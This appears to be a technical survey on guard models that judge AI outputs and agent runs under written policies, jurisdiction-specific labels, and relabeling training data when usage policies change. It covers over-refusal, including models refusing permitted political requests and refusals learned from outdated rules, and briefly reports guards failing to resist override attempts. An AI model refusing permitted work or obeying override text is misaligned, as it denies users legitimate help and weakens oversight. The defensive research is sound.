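In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models had to apply several policies at once, and a case counted as right only if the verdict was correct under every policy. The larger model was right in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, 86% accuracy on each would produce a score of about 47%. A developer should therefore ask for results on each policy separately.

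The report also warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. As with generated citations, making the models copy the sentences they rely on would expose some of these inventions.

### Guards under unfamiliar rules

A model that accepts a policy as input may still judge by the policy it was trained on. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, found this in image guards trained on a single policy, which did much worse under unfamiliar ones. Their test applies five policies to the same images. The strictest forbids a picture of a couple embracing, which would normally be acceptable. Their method first trains a model to describe unsafe images without judging them, then uses reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that are correct under the policy in the prompt.

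*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, includes changing rules in the training data. The researchers take an example, edit the rule by widening it, narrowing it or adding an exemption, and then relabel the example under the edited rule. A message recommending a dose might violate a rule against medical advice but comply once the rule exempts advice that a pharmacist has approved. The model can't succeed by memorizing that messages about doses are unsafe, because the right answer depends on the rule's wording.

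SingGuard gives a quick verdict and can then check the rules one by one before a final answer. The researchers were concerned that the reasoning would merely justify the quick verdict, so reinforcement learning doesn't update the first word of the response. The reward,

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{binary}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{category}},$$

depends on the final answer, mostly on whether "safe" or "unsafe" is correct and partly on whether the model names the right rule. In tests with changed rules, accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. About a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the edited rules, since SingGuard had a great deal of other safety training.

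In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) turn every policy into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 54.1 million samples. Many of these pair the same harmful text with a question it matches and a question about a neighboring category, so the model has to learn to distinguish between categories as well as detect harm in general.

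To see how it handles unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral was tested on a separate hierarchy with 52 leaf categories, none of which exactly matches a training category. It had an F1 score of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the much larger and slower gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real violations with the share of violations that the model catches. But ten of the 12 top-level categories have a loose counterpart in the training data, so the test mostly covers familiar harms with new names and boundaries. A company rule with no such counterpart could be harder.

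*Shieldstral* also reports that training on public safety data alone gave an F1 score of 61.1% on a validation set, and that adding the generated pairs raised it to 84.4%. The same language models wrote the validation set and the generated pairs, so part of the gain may come from a shared writing style. Still, the result suggests that a developer should generate near misses between neighboring categories.

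*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen et al., 2026) describes a middle ground between storing policies in model weights and keeping them as text. The system turns each written policy into a separate learned entry, then scores how closely a reply matches each entry to show which policies the reply seems to violate. A developer can add or remove one entry without changing the rest, but adding a policy still takes a few labeled examples, and any further training of the shared parts can change the old entries. The system judges and rewrites chat replies, so its use for agents is still a proposal.

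### Choosing the right policy for an agent's run

The guards above mostly judge chats and images. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with full agent trajectories and addresses the problem of deciding which policy applies. For example, deleting a file may be fine in a personal workspace but need approval in a shared one.

RePolicy reads an agent's run and a short description of each policy in a library. It then fetches the full text of up to five policies, explains its judgment, and labels the run safe or unsafe. The training set has more than 20,000 generated runs, each paired with a policy, an explanation and a label. The researchers wrote the policies to fit the kinds of operation in these runs, so they don't have legal sources. The released library has 30 policies with 358 clauses.

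A model with 4 billion parameters first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

$$R = w_1 F + w_2 P + w_3 V.$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the format is valid, $P$ is 1 if the model fetched the right policy, and $V$ is 1 if the verdict is correct. Otherwise, each is 0. The $w$ values are weights. The training program shuffled the policies, gave them new identifiers and added decoys, so that the model had to match each policy's description to the run.

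Across 7,369 trajectories from six benchmarks, the average F1 score for unsafe runs was 88.2%. The best of 19 other systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 84.2%. One of the benchmarks, AgentHazard, contains only unsafe runs, so a guard that flagged every run would score 100% on it. Without AgentHazard, the average falls to 85.9%, and the next best system is GPT-5.4, at 82.3%.

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning by imitation, which raised the average score from 58.5% to 87.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.2%. But on OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools such as browsers and file systems, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 72.2% to 62.8%. A developer whose agents use similar tools might prefer the version from before reinforcement learning.

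The model found the right policy about 98.5% of the time, up from 94.4%. But a choice counts as correct if the right policy is anywhere among those fetched, and the average number fetched rose from 1.9 to 3.2. Some of the gain may therefore come from fetching more policies. The model rarely fetched decoys, so it wasn't choosing at random.

These experiments use new trajectories but don't test policies withheld from training. They also assume that the library always contains a policy that applies. For a developer who wants to add a rule after training, the important test would be to remove one policy and all its trajectories from the training data, then put the policy back in the library and measure how well the guard applies it.

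### Judging a run and acting well

Jiang and colleagues point out that their training improves the guard's assessments but doesn't change the agent's behavior. Their guard also judged recorded runs, in which any harmful email had already been sent. To prevent harm, a guard would have to judge a run in progress and decide when to stop it.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty. A guard can review the whole run against a policy it has been given, while an agent has to notice during ordinary work that a rule applies. *EU-Agent-Bench* measures whether agents notice, because its requests are harmless and don't ask for anything illegal. Even a high F1 score for a guard can't replace such a test.

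Guards could still filter generated trajectories for training or supply part of the reward in reinforcement learning, as the reward model does in deliberative alignment. But the agent may then learn the guard's mistakes, so people should check a sample of the guard's verdicts for each clause.

### When each design fits

Fixed categories work well for rules that are stable and easy to check in a tool call, especially when the developer already has thousands of good labels. They also suit small, fast classifiers.

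Training a model on the text of the rules is better for rules that require judgment and apply to nearly every task, such as when to ask before an irreversible action. The agent then doesn't have to read the same pages each time. The evidence from deliberative alignment and *STAR-1* concerns chat, so this approach needs separate testing on agents' tool calls.

Rules that change often or differ between customers belong in a document that the agent reads at the time of use. The wholesaler's rule on phone numbers is an example, because no developer will retrain a model for one furniture company.

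The most serious prohibitions, such as the ban on child sexual abuse material, shouldn't depend on the policy or instructions a model receives. A model that follows any policy it receives will also follow one that permits too much, and the most permissive policy of Piao and colleagues labels no image unsafe. Attackers can also try to override the supplied text. When OpenAI tested this with user messages, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was based on. The test covered chat use, which OpenAI doesn't recommend for this model, but an agent that reads emails from strangers faces similar attempts.

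### A hybrid that keeps the categories

A developer can train on the text of the rules and still keep its categories. GPT-5's safety training already does this for chat. In Yuan and colleagues' method, a prompt's category determines which specification the model and the graders use.

For agents, the definition sheet can play the part of the specification. This version is a proposal:

1. Give every scenario a leaf category and a provenance tag, as before.
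2. When a model generates a compliant run, put the definition sheet in its prompt, with numbered rules, and have its reasoning cite the number it applies.
3. Remove the sheet from some of the training examples, so that the agent learns the rules, and leave it in others, so that the agent learns to read them.
4. For some of the examples that keep the sheet, edit a rule and work out the correct action again.
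5. On held-out scenarios, report the violation rate for each category with and without the sheet.

For the wholesaler, one sheet would forbid giving private numbers to sales staff, and another would allow it with the customer's consent. Both cases would use the same request and the same customer record, which shows consent. The agent should pass `business_phone` as the argument under the stricter sheet, but could pass `private_phone` under the other. If it offers the private number in both cases, it isn't following the text. If it withholds the number in both, it may have memorized the old rule, and the developer will have to retrain it before a change to the document has any effect.

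The categories stay the same while the wording changes, so the developer can compare results before and after an edit. The provenance tag should therefore record which version of the sheet the model was given and whether the sheet was still in the prompt during training.

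## Training one agent for several jurisdictions

The furniture wholesaler can swap one definition sheet for another, but an agent's weights are the same in every country where it runs. Suppose a call center has its agent score recordings of employees' voices for signs of frustration. The AI Act bans this in Lisbon unless it serves a medical or safety purpose, but there may be no rule against it in Ohio. A developer who trains on labeled runs has to decide what the agent should learn from this one.

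### Shared rules, different thresholds and conflicts

| Kind of category | Examples | What differs between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Near-universal | Fraud, malware | Definitions and penalties, but rarely the verdict on a clear case |
| Different thresholds | Privacy, professional advice | Ages, licenses, and the consent or approval an act needs |
| Conflicting | Political speech | Whether the act is wrong at all |

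Thresholds can differ even under a single law. The GDPR lets each EU country choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data. If an agent opens an account for a 14-year-old based on her own consent, the run may comply with the law in one EU country and violate it in another.

This sorting works best for leaf categories. Selling stolen medical records is illegal almost everywhere, although it falls under privacy.

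### The EU, US and Chinese texts in 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared the government texts behind its taxonomy. The EU and Chinese texts each covered 23 of the 45 level 3 categories. For the US, the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another. Only seven of the EU's categories had mandatory requirements under the AI Act.

The paper says all three share seven categories, but it lists ten: automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in regulated fields, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, violations of specific rights, privacy violations, sensitive data, discrimination, and other crimes. Fraud and malware aren't listed separately, probably because ordinary criminal law already covers them, so texts about AI don't reliably show which rules are universal.

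Each government also had concerns that the others didn't mention. Only the EU addressed the exploitation of age, disability or social situation, only the US addressed harm to workers, and only China addressed disruption of the social order. The US column is now out of date, because its only source was the executive order that President Trump revoked.

### China's 31 content risks

China's list of content risks now has a firmer basis. It appears in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025:

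| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, use of a person's likeness, defamation |
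| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable content in medical or financial services |

Under the standard, labels for safety training should cover all 31 risks, and a second person has to approve each labeled example. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of the listed risks.

Providers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each risk in the first two groups and 20 or more for each of the others. By the rule of three, a model that passes all 50 independent questions for a risk could still fail about 6% of the time, or about 15% if there are only 20 questions.

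Two more banks have at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model must refuse, and the second contains questions it must not refuse. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model that avoids those subjects altogether would fail. Providers must update all three banks at least monthly.

The list describes content, but an agent can breach many of its entries through a tool call, for example by emailing a client's secret price list to a competitor. The standard covers services offered to the public, so it may not apply to an agent that works only inside one company.

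### Stated aims and the censorship objection

The Standardization Administration of China cites the new security risks of generative AI as the reason for the standard. According to Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the government rules behind it, the Interim Measures of 2023, aim to encourage innovation while protecting privacy and public safety. The EU's stated aims for the AI Act are similar. Gardhouse and colleagues summarize them as protecting fundamental rights and safety and supporting innovation that fits EU values.

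But the Interim Measures also require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* argues that pressure on companies to avoid subjects such as "subverting state power" and "damaging state interests" amounts to censorship.

Pan and Xu tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the five American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology is an unlikely explanation. The study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, but the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was the only one of the four released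 before the Interim Measures took effect.

The objection is convincing for the entries on subversion, national image and national unity, but not for the whole list. An introductory note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of an earlier draft, makes a similar distinction. It describes risks such as algorithmic bias and disclosure of personal data as widely recognized, and guidelines on China's political system and history as specific to a "tightly censored" internet.

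Developers who want to serve the Chinese public can't ignore the disputed entries, because registration with the regulator is mandatory. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS. A developer can stay out of that market, but if it enters, its records should mark these clauses as applying only to mainland China, so that nobody later mistakes them for general safety rules.

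### Federal and state law in the United States

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. There have been several attempts to override them, and the states' own laws have changed too:

- **December 2025:** President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws.
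- **March 2026:** The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress.
- **May 2026:** Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one based on giving people notice.
- **June 2026:** A bipartisan House draft would have allowed federal law to override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
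- **July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would give way where it conflicts with federal regulation.
- **November 2026:** Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed that state laws more protective than the bill should stand.

The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Until Congress or a court decides otherwise, it's safer to treat state laws as in force and to record the state as well as the country.

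The dispute has a limited effect on agent training. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave general laws in place, along with rules for the organizations and people who use AI.

### Four ways to train for different laws

| Design | Over-refusal | If the location is unknown or false | Maintenance |
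|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | Highest | No effect | A new ban in any country changes training for everyone |
| Common core only | Lowest | No effect on the core, but the agent misses local rules everywhere | Low for the developer, high for its customers |
| Labels that depend on a stated jurisdiction | Low if the location is right | The agent applies the wrong law | Someone has to track every country, but each change affects only that country's labels |
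| Regional models or filters | Limited to the region | The request goes to the wrong model or filter | Very high for models, moderate for filters |

**Applying the strictest rule everywhere** is simple, but the refusals add up. If 20 countries each ban a different 1% of otherwise lawful requests, an agent that obeys all 20 refuses 20% of them, even though each user's local law requires it to refuse only 1%. This approach also fails when laws conflict, such as when one country requires a bank to report a suspicious payment and another forbids it to share the customer's data.

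Some countries' speech restrictions may already be affecting users elsewhere. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers in Australia asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about five countries and territories with permissive speech laws, such as Japan and Chile, and 34% of those about five restrictive countries, such as Thailand and Turkey. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited the country's law against insulting royalty, which doesn't apply to a user in Australia.

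The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause. Training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute, and some models mentioned the danger to protesters. Training data is a plausible cause because models can absorb one country's official phrasing without anyone intending it. In a *Nature* study reported by Fortune (2026), several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Jurisdiction labels added in post-training wouldn't remove such material.

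**A common core** contains only rules that nearly every country shares, and customers add local rules through the agent's instructions. This suits a developer with many business customers, but a small company may not know which local rules to add. The developer can also limit what local instructions may do. OpenAI, for instance, has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover products that other companies build on its models.

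With **labels that depend on a stated jurisdiction**, the agent learns to read a location and choose the matching behavior. This design avoids more unnecessary refusals than the others while still teaching local rules, but it works only if the location is correct.

**Regional models or filters** keep one country's restrictions from affecting users elsewhere. Social media companies already block some posts only in the country whose law requires it, which the Oversight Board describes as less restrictive than removing them everywhere. An agent's filter has to run before each tool call, because blocking the final reply can't undo an email the agent has already sent. Separate models take far more work than filters, because each model needs its own tests. With 200 clauses and 60 held-out tests per clause, that is 12,000 tests per model. OpenAI is exploring localized systems that still rely on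 a global model, and is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum.

The most sensible choice is probably a combination in which every agent learns the common core and labels depend on jurisdiction where thresholds differ. If the developer applies restrictions on political speech at all, it would keep them in regional filters, not in weights that people in other countries use.

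### When the location is missing or false

Models tend to guess a missing location from the user's language. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models English and Chinese versions of 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They tested each version with three kinds of instruction, which produced 2,520 answers. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed US rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. All seven models showed the same tendency, whether an American or a Chinese company had developed them.

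Without the demand for a single answer, many responses compared several countries or stayed general. An agent often can't do either, because a tool call needs one tax rate or one notice period. The single-answer results may therefore be the better guide to how agents behave, although the study tested only chat. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location, or at least stating which country an answer assumes.

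Whether an agent should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the stricter law applies, $L$ the harm from breaking it, $R$ the cost of a needless refusal and $c$ the cost of asking. The expected costs are

$$\text{act: } pL \qquad \text{refuse: } (1-p)R \qquad \text{ask: } c.$$

With $L = 100$, $R = 10$ and $c = 1$, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever $p$ is between 1% and 90%. If the agent works overnight and nobody can answer until morning, $c$ might be 8, and that range narrows to between 8% and 20%. It's better to establish the location before such a run begins.

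Users may also lie about where they are, so the agent should take the location from the company's settings, not the user's message. Some training examples should include a conflict between the two. If the settings name Portugal and a user claims to be in Ohio, the agent should follow the settings or ask an administrator. Rules in the common core should apply whatever the location field contains.

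### One trajectory with two labels

In the call center run, the agent sends an employee's recording to a voice analysis tool and reports a frustration score. Suppose a lawyer finds no rule against this in Ohio. The training record then needs two entries for the same trajectory:

| Field | Portugal | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | CALL-EMO-12 | CALL-EMO-12 |
| Decisive step | Step 4: `score_emotion` | Step 4: `score_emotion` |
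| Jurisdiction shown to the model | EU, Portugal | US, Ohio |
| Source and version | AI Act, Article 5(1)(f), as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | No rule found in federal or Ohio law, search of November 30, 2026 |
| Label | Violation | No violation found |

The Ohio label covers only the law. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits inferring employees' emotions, so an agent built on its models should decline in Ohio too, with the policy as the source.

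If someone drops the jurisdiction field, the same input has two opposite labels. Suppose the data contains 300 such runs labeled under EU law and 100 labeled under Ohio law, and a developer trains a guard model to estimate the probability $q$ of a violation. The standard training loss is

$$-300 \ln q - 100 \ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 300/400 = 75\%$. The guard would flag the run in both places and be wrong every time in Ohio. With the numbers reversed, it would miss every violation in Lisbon. The law with more examples wins, so the training budget ends up deciding which country's rule the guard applies.

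The jurisdiction has to be in the text that the model reads during training and use, because a field stored only in a database never reaches the model. Before training, a program can search for identical inputs with different labels to find records whose text is missing the jurisdiction.

### User, server and affected person in three countries

Suppose the supervisor who requests the score is in Ohio, the server is in Singapore and the employee is in Lisbon, where the office uses the score to set her shifts. A single "location" field can't represent this case.

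According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based; systems whose output is used in the EU; and affected people in the EU. The run therefore falls under EU law, even though neither the supervisor nor the server is in the EU. A filter that checked only the supervisor's IP address would miss it.

If the supervisor is in Lisbon and the employee is in Ohio, the Act could still apply, because someone in the EU uses the output. That run should be labeled "uncertain" until a lawyer has checked it.

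The record should store where the user, the server and the affected person are, and where someone uses the result. A separate field should list the laws a reviewer considers applicable. If any of them bans the action, the agent should decline, which causes far fewer refusals than applying the strictest law in the world. But if another listed law requires the action, the agent should stop and ask a person.

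### What experiments have tested so far

Research on agents rarely specifies a jurisdiction. Of the 12 agent benchmarks compared in *EU-Agent-Bench*, nine name none.

The largest comparison of requests under two legal systems concerns chat models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, used Chinese and US court cases to write 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts. They then measured how often ten models avoided giving that help:

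| Model | Chinese cases | US cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B, without reasoning | 71.7% | 49.6% |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 57.2% |

A model's safety in one legal setting poorly predicted its safety in the other. But the two sets contain different crimes and stories, so the differences in safety don't show that a model applied the wrong country's law. To test that, researchers would have to present the same act under both laws.

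Wang and colleagues also trained models on existing safety datasets from both countries. Fine-tuning on example answers from several of the datasets made the models less safe, and training on preferences between answers helped only a little. None of this training used labels that varied by jurisdiction.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent, or even a chat model, on such labels. The closest substitute is SingGuard's training on edited rules. A direct test could train an agent on runs from three countries and test it on a fourth, whose rules would appear only in the instructions. It should report violations and false refusals when the country is stated correctly, when it is stated incorrectly and when it is left out.

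## Relabeling and retiring data when the rules change

The correct label for a trajectory can depend on the date as well as the country. In June 2024, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited soliciting votes for a candidate. The version in force since November 12, 2026 allows an agent to write honest campaign letters. A developer who follows this policy but keeps all the old examples will train new agents to refuse permitted work.

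When a source text changes, the work goes in this order:

1. Compare the old and new versions clause by clause.
2. Classify each change.
3. Find the affected examples by their provenance tags.
4. Search for affected examples that lack the tag.
5. Relabel or retire them, and write new ones where needed.
6. Retrain the model.
7. Test it under both the old and the new rule.
8. Record what changed, when and why.

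### Comparing two versions

The developer should pair each old clause with the new clause that covers the same conduct, even if it has moved. An old clause without a match may have been removed, and a new clause without a match may have been added.

Summaries of changes are a poor substitute for comparing the policies themselves. A model wrote ConductAtlas's summary of Anthropic's November 2026 policy, and no person reviewed it. The summary presents the division into three sets of rules and the ban on developing weapons as new, but both were already in Anthropic's policy of June 6, 2024. It also omits the change that Rijo noticed, which lets Anthropic act when it only suspects a violation.

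A company's own account of its policy changes also needs checking. In August 2025, Anthropic announced clearer wording on law enforcement and stated that the update didn't change what was allowed. The June 2024 policy explicitly allowed police to analyze data to find missing persons. Anthropic's current policy bans tracking people without their consent, including in law enforcement investigations, and its exceptions don't mention missing persons. An AI agent that searches phone records to help police find a lost hiker complied with the June 2024 policy, but its compliance is now uncertain at best. Anthropic published two other versions in between, so comparing only the first and last texts doesn't show when the exception disappeared.

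Legislators also move clauses. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other systems. A bank that bought its credit-scoring system may now be able to have an agent load data on customers' ethnic origin for a bias check. Someone who looked only for changes to Article 5 would miss this. Many of the Omnibus's other changes need no relabeling because they concern provider duties, such as teaching staff about AI.

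### Classifying the change

Guidance can change a label while the rule's wording stays the same. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits political campaigning, and the company's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that this means campaign messaging at scale. A single letter for one volunteer may therefore fall outside the ban.

| Change | Real case | What to do with old examples | What to write |
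|---|---|---|---|
| Added | The AI Act's bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | Search all categories for runs the new rule covers | A definition sheet and a full set of examples |
| Widened | Anthropic's criminal justice clause covered making determinations in 2024 and now also covers suggesting decisions | Recheck compliant runs, since some are now violations | Cases that only the wider rule covers |
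| Narrowed | Anthropic's ban on inferring emotions now excludes medical and safety uses | Recheck violations and refusals | Permitted runs, and prohibited ones that look similar |
| Removed | Anthropic's ban on personalized campaign targeting | Look for another clause that still bans the conduct, then retag, relabel or retire | Runs in which the agent does the task |
| Reworded or moved | Anthropic's rules on fake accounts, now mostly in one section | Check a sample, keep the labels and update the tags | Usually nothing |
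| Reinterpreted | OpenAI's definition of political campaigning | Recheck borderline runs | Cases on both sides of the new line |

Two labelers can test whether a change is only a rewording by applying the new text to a sample of the clause's existing runs. If a label changes, the rule has probably changed.

Unlike an amendment, a court ruling usually settles what the clause has meant all along. Labels that conflict with the ruling were already wrong, so the developer should mark them "corrected" instead of "superseded". Earlier test results that relied on those labels also need correcting.

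### What fits into 131 days

*Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives the timetable for the two new bans in Article 5. The Official Journal published the regulation on July 24, 2026. It entered into force on July 27, and the bans applied from December 2, 131 days after publication. A developer who followed the legislation had 156 days to prepare, because the Council of the EU approved the text on June 29.

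This invented plan is for a team with four reviewers:

| Days | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | July 24–30 | Save and compare the texts, and classify the changes |
| 8–21 | July 31–August 13 | Write two definition sheets, get a lawyer's review and measure agreement between labelers |
| 22–35 | August 14–27 | Search the existing data |
| 36–63 | August 28–September 24 | Write and review 1,400 examples, including 300 held-out tests for each ban |
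| 64–84 | September 25–October 15 | Train and test |
| 85–105 | October 16–November 5 | Fix failures, then train and test again |
| 106–131 | November 6–December 1 | Release the model in stages, with some time in reserve |

Review has the least spare time of any stage. If two people each spend ten minutes on every example, 1,400 examples take 467 hours. Four reviewers working 30 hours a week have 480 hours in four weeks. The examples for the child sexual abuse material category are only short requests and refusals.

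The plan can't settle what the bans mean in borderline cases. The European Commission's guidelines were still a draft when the bans took effect. The developer has to label runs from the regulation's text and recitals, mark the doubtful ones, and recheck them when the final guidelines appear.

Usage policies leave less time. Anthropic published its latest revision on October 8, 2026, and its policy page gives November 12 as the effective date, 35 days later. The 2025 revision allowed 31 days. Under the plan above, the developer would not have written any new examples by day 35. Unless it has a faster process, it may have to rely in the meantime on updated instructions or a policy-conditioned model that reads the new text.

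A model trained on a stricter rule should be in use before that rule takes effect, but a model trained on a looser rule should be deployed only once the old rule ends.

### How a correct refusal becomes a wrong label

Anthropic loosened its rules on political content in two stages. In August 2025, the company said its broad ban on lobbying and campaign content had limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, the rules prohibited deceptive or disruptive uses, along with voter and campaign targeting. Rijo reports that the November 2026 version drops the ban on personalized targeting.

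| Request to the agent | June 6, 2024 | September 15, 2025 | November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a speech for a mayoral candidate | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write to each voter about an issue chosen from her profile | Violation | Violation | Allowed if the letters are honest and the campaign may use the data |
| Send voters a false polling date | Violation | Violation | Violation |

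Under the first two versions, the model was supposed to decline the second request. The training record would have marked that refusal "compliant", fine-tuning would have taught the model to imitate it, and a reward check would have given it a high score. Under the current version, the same refusal is a mistake if the conditions are met. The developer must therefore change the label, the example to imitate, and the reward check. If the old check stays, reinforcement learning will keep rewarding refusals.

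Refusals based on an outdated rule could easily outnumber the violations the rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while about 0.002% involved requests that broke the election rules. If an outdated rule made the model refuse 1% of the political conversations, it would cause about 29 needless refusals for every violating request.

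That ratio is rough, since 0.002% of 250,000 is only about five conversations. It also doesn't measure severity, because one person with an agent could send false polling dates to thousands of voters.

### Estimating what the tags miss

Suppose a developer has 50,000 trajectories and finds 1,200 affected ones by searching for the old targeting rule's tags. Other affected trajectories may lack the tag because a script dropped it or the writer cited a different clause.

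To estimate how many, the developer needs a second search that ignores tags. A model could look for runs in which an agent uses voter data, for example. Suppose reviewers confirm 200 affected runs from that search, and 180 of them have the tag. The tags then catch 90% of affected runs, so the estimated total is

$$\frac{1{,}200}{0.9} \approx 1{,}333,$$

and the tags miss about 133. With a sample of 200, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 85% and 93%, which means roughly 90 to 210 missed runs. The number could be higher still if both searches tend to find the same obvious cases.

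It's better to search the untagged runs for near-duplicates of known cases, runs from the same prompt template, and refusals in scenarios with the same tools. Reading runs at random would be much slower. If 133 of the remaining 48,800 runs are affected, reviewers would find about three in every 1,000 they read.

If nobody finds the 133, about 10% of the affected examples will contradict the rest. That may do little damage if they are scattered. But if a script dropped the tag from every Spanish-language run, the agent could learn to write campaign letters in English and refuse them in Spanish.

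### Relabel or retire

Relabeling works when the run contains every fact the new rule depends on. A run in which the agent wrote honest, targeted campaign letters can change from "violation" to "compliant" if the instructions show that the campaign may use the voters' data. If they don't, the developer should retire the run, add that fact to the scenario, and run the scenario again.

Old refusals are harder to reuse. A refusal usually ends the run before the agent has made any of the tool calls that the newly permitted task requires. The developer can relabel it as an over-refusal and use it as the worse of two responses in a comparison, but the agent still needs a new run to imitate. The developer can usually keep the scenario.

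### Why retiring data doesn't change a trained model

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In a simplified form, the weights after $T$ steps are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the gradient, calculated from the examples in step $t$. Withdrawing an example from the database leaves $\theta_T$ exactly as it was. The developer also can't simply subtract that example's contribution, because every later gradient depended on weights it had already changed.

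Further training without the old refusals may not help much either, because the remaining data may not teach the model to accept the newly permitted task. The model may also have learned the refusal partly from examples that are still correct, such as refusals to spread lies about an election.

### Three ways to correct the model

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Load a copy of the model saved before it saw the old examples, then repeat the later training with corrected data | The developer has to repeat and retest everything that came after |
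| Add counterexamples | Continue training the current model on runs that follow the new rule | The model may forget other skills or overcorrect |
| Unlearning | Change the weights to make the old responses less likely while trying to preserve other behavior | It doesn't by itself teach the right response |

**Retraining from a checkpoint** is the cleanest method if the checkpoint predates the old examples. It can also be quick for small models. STAR-1's fine-tuning of a small chat model on 1,000 examples took less than an hour. *AgentDoG 1.5* also used about 1,000 examples to train guard models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. For guards of that size, retraining from a checkpoint should be the default. Agents take more work to retrain because they also have to practice with tools. *AgentDoG 1.5* reduces some of that work with simulated environments, more than 10,000 of which can run at once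 on a standard eight-core machine. However, a simulation may miss problems that real tools would expose.

**Counterexamples** suit a large agent that needs a quick correction. STAR-1 shows that a small dataset can strongly affect how often chat models refuse, although it doesn't show that removing one kind of refusal is equally easy. Fine-tuning can make a model forget skills. The small agent that Loye and colleagues fine-tuned became much worse at calling tools, while reinforcement learning did far less damage. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, as it did in the study of Chinese and US legal cases.

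These results come from different kinds of training, so we can't use them to predict the effect of correcting a single rule. But they suggest mixing the counterexamples with ordinary tool tasks and cases that remain prohibited. For example, a training round that teaches an agent to write targeted letters should also include cases involving false polling dates, which are still prohibited.

**Unlearning** often works by minimizing an expression such as

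$$L_{\text{keep}} - \beta L_{\text{forget}}.$$

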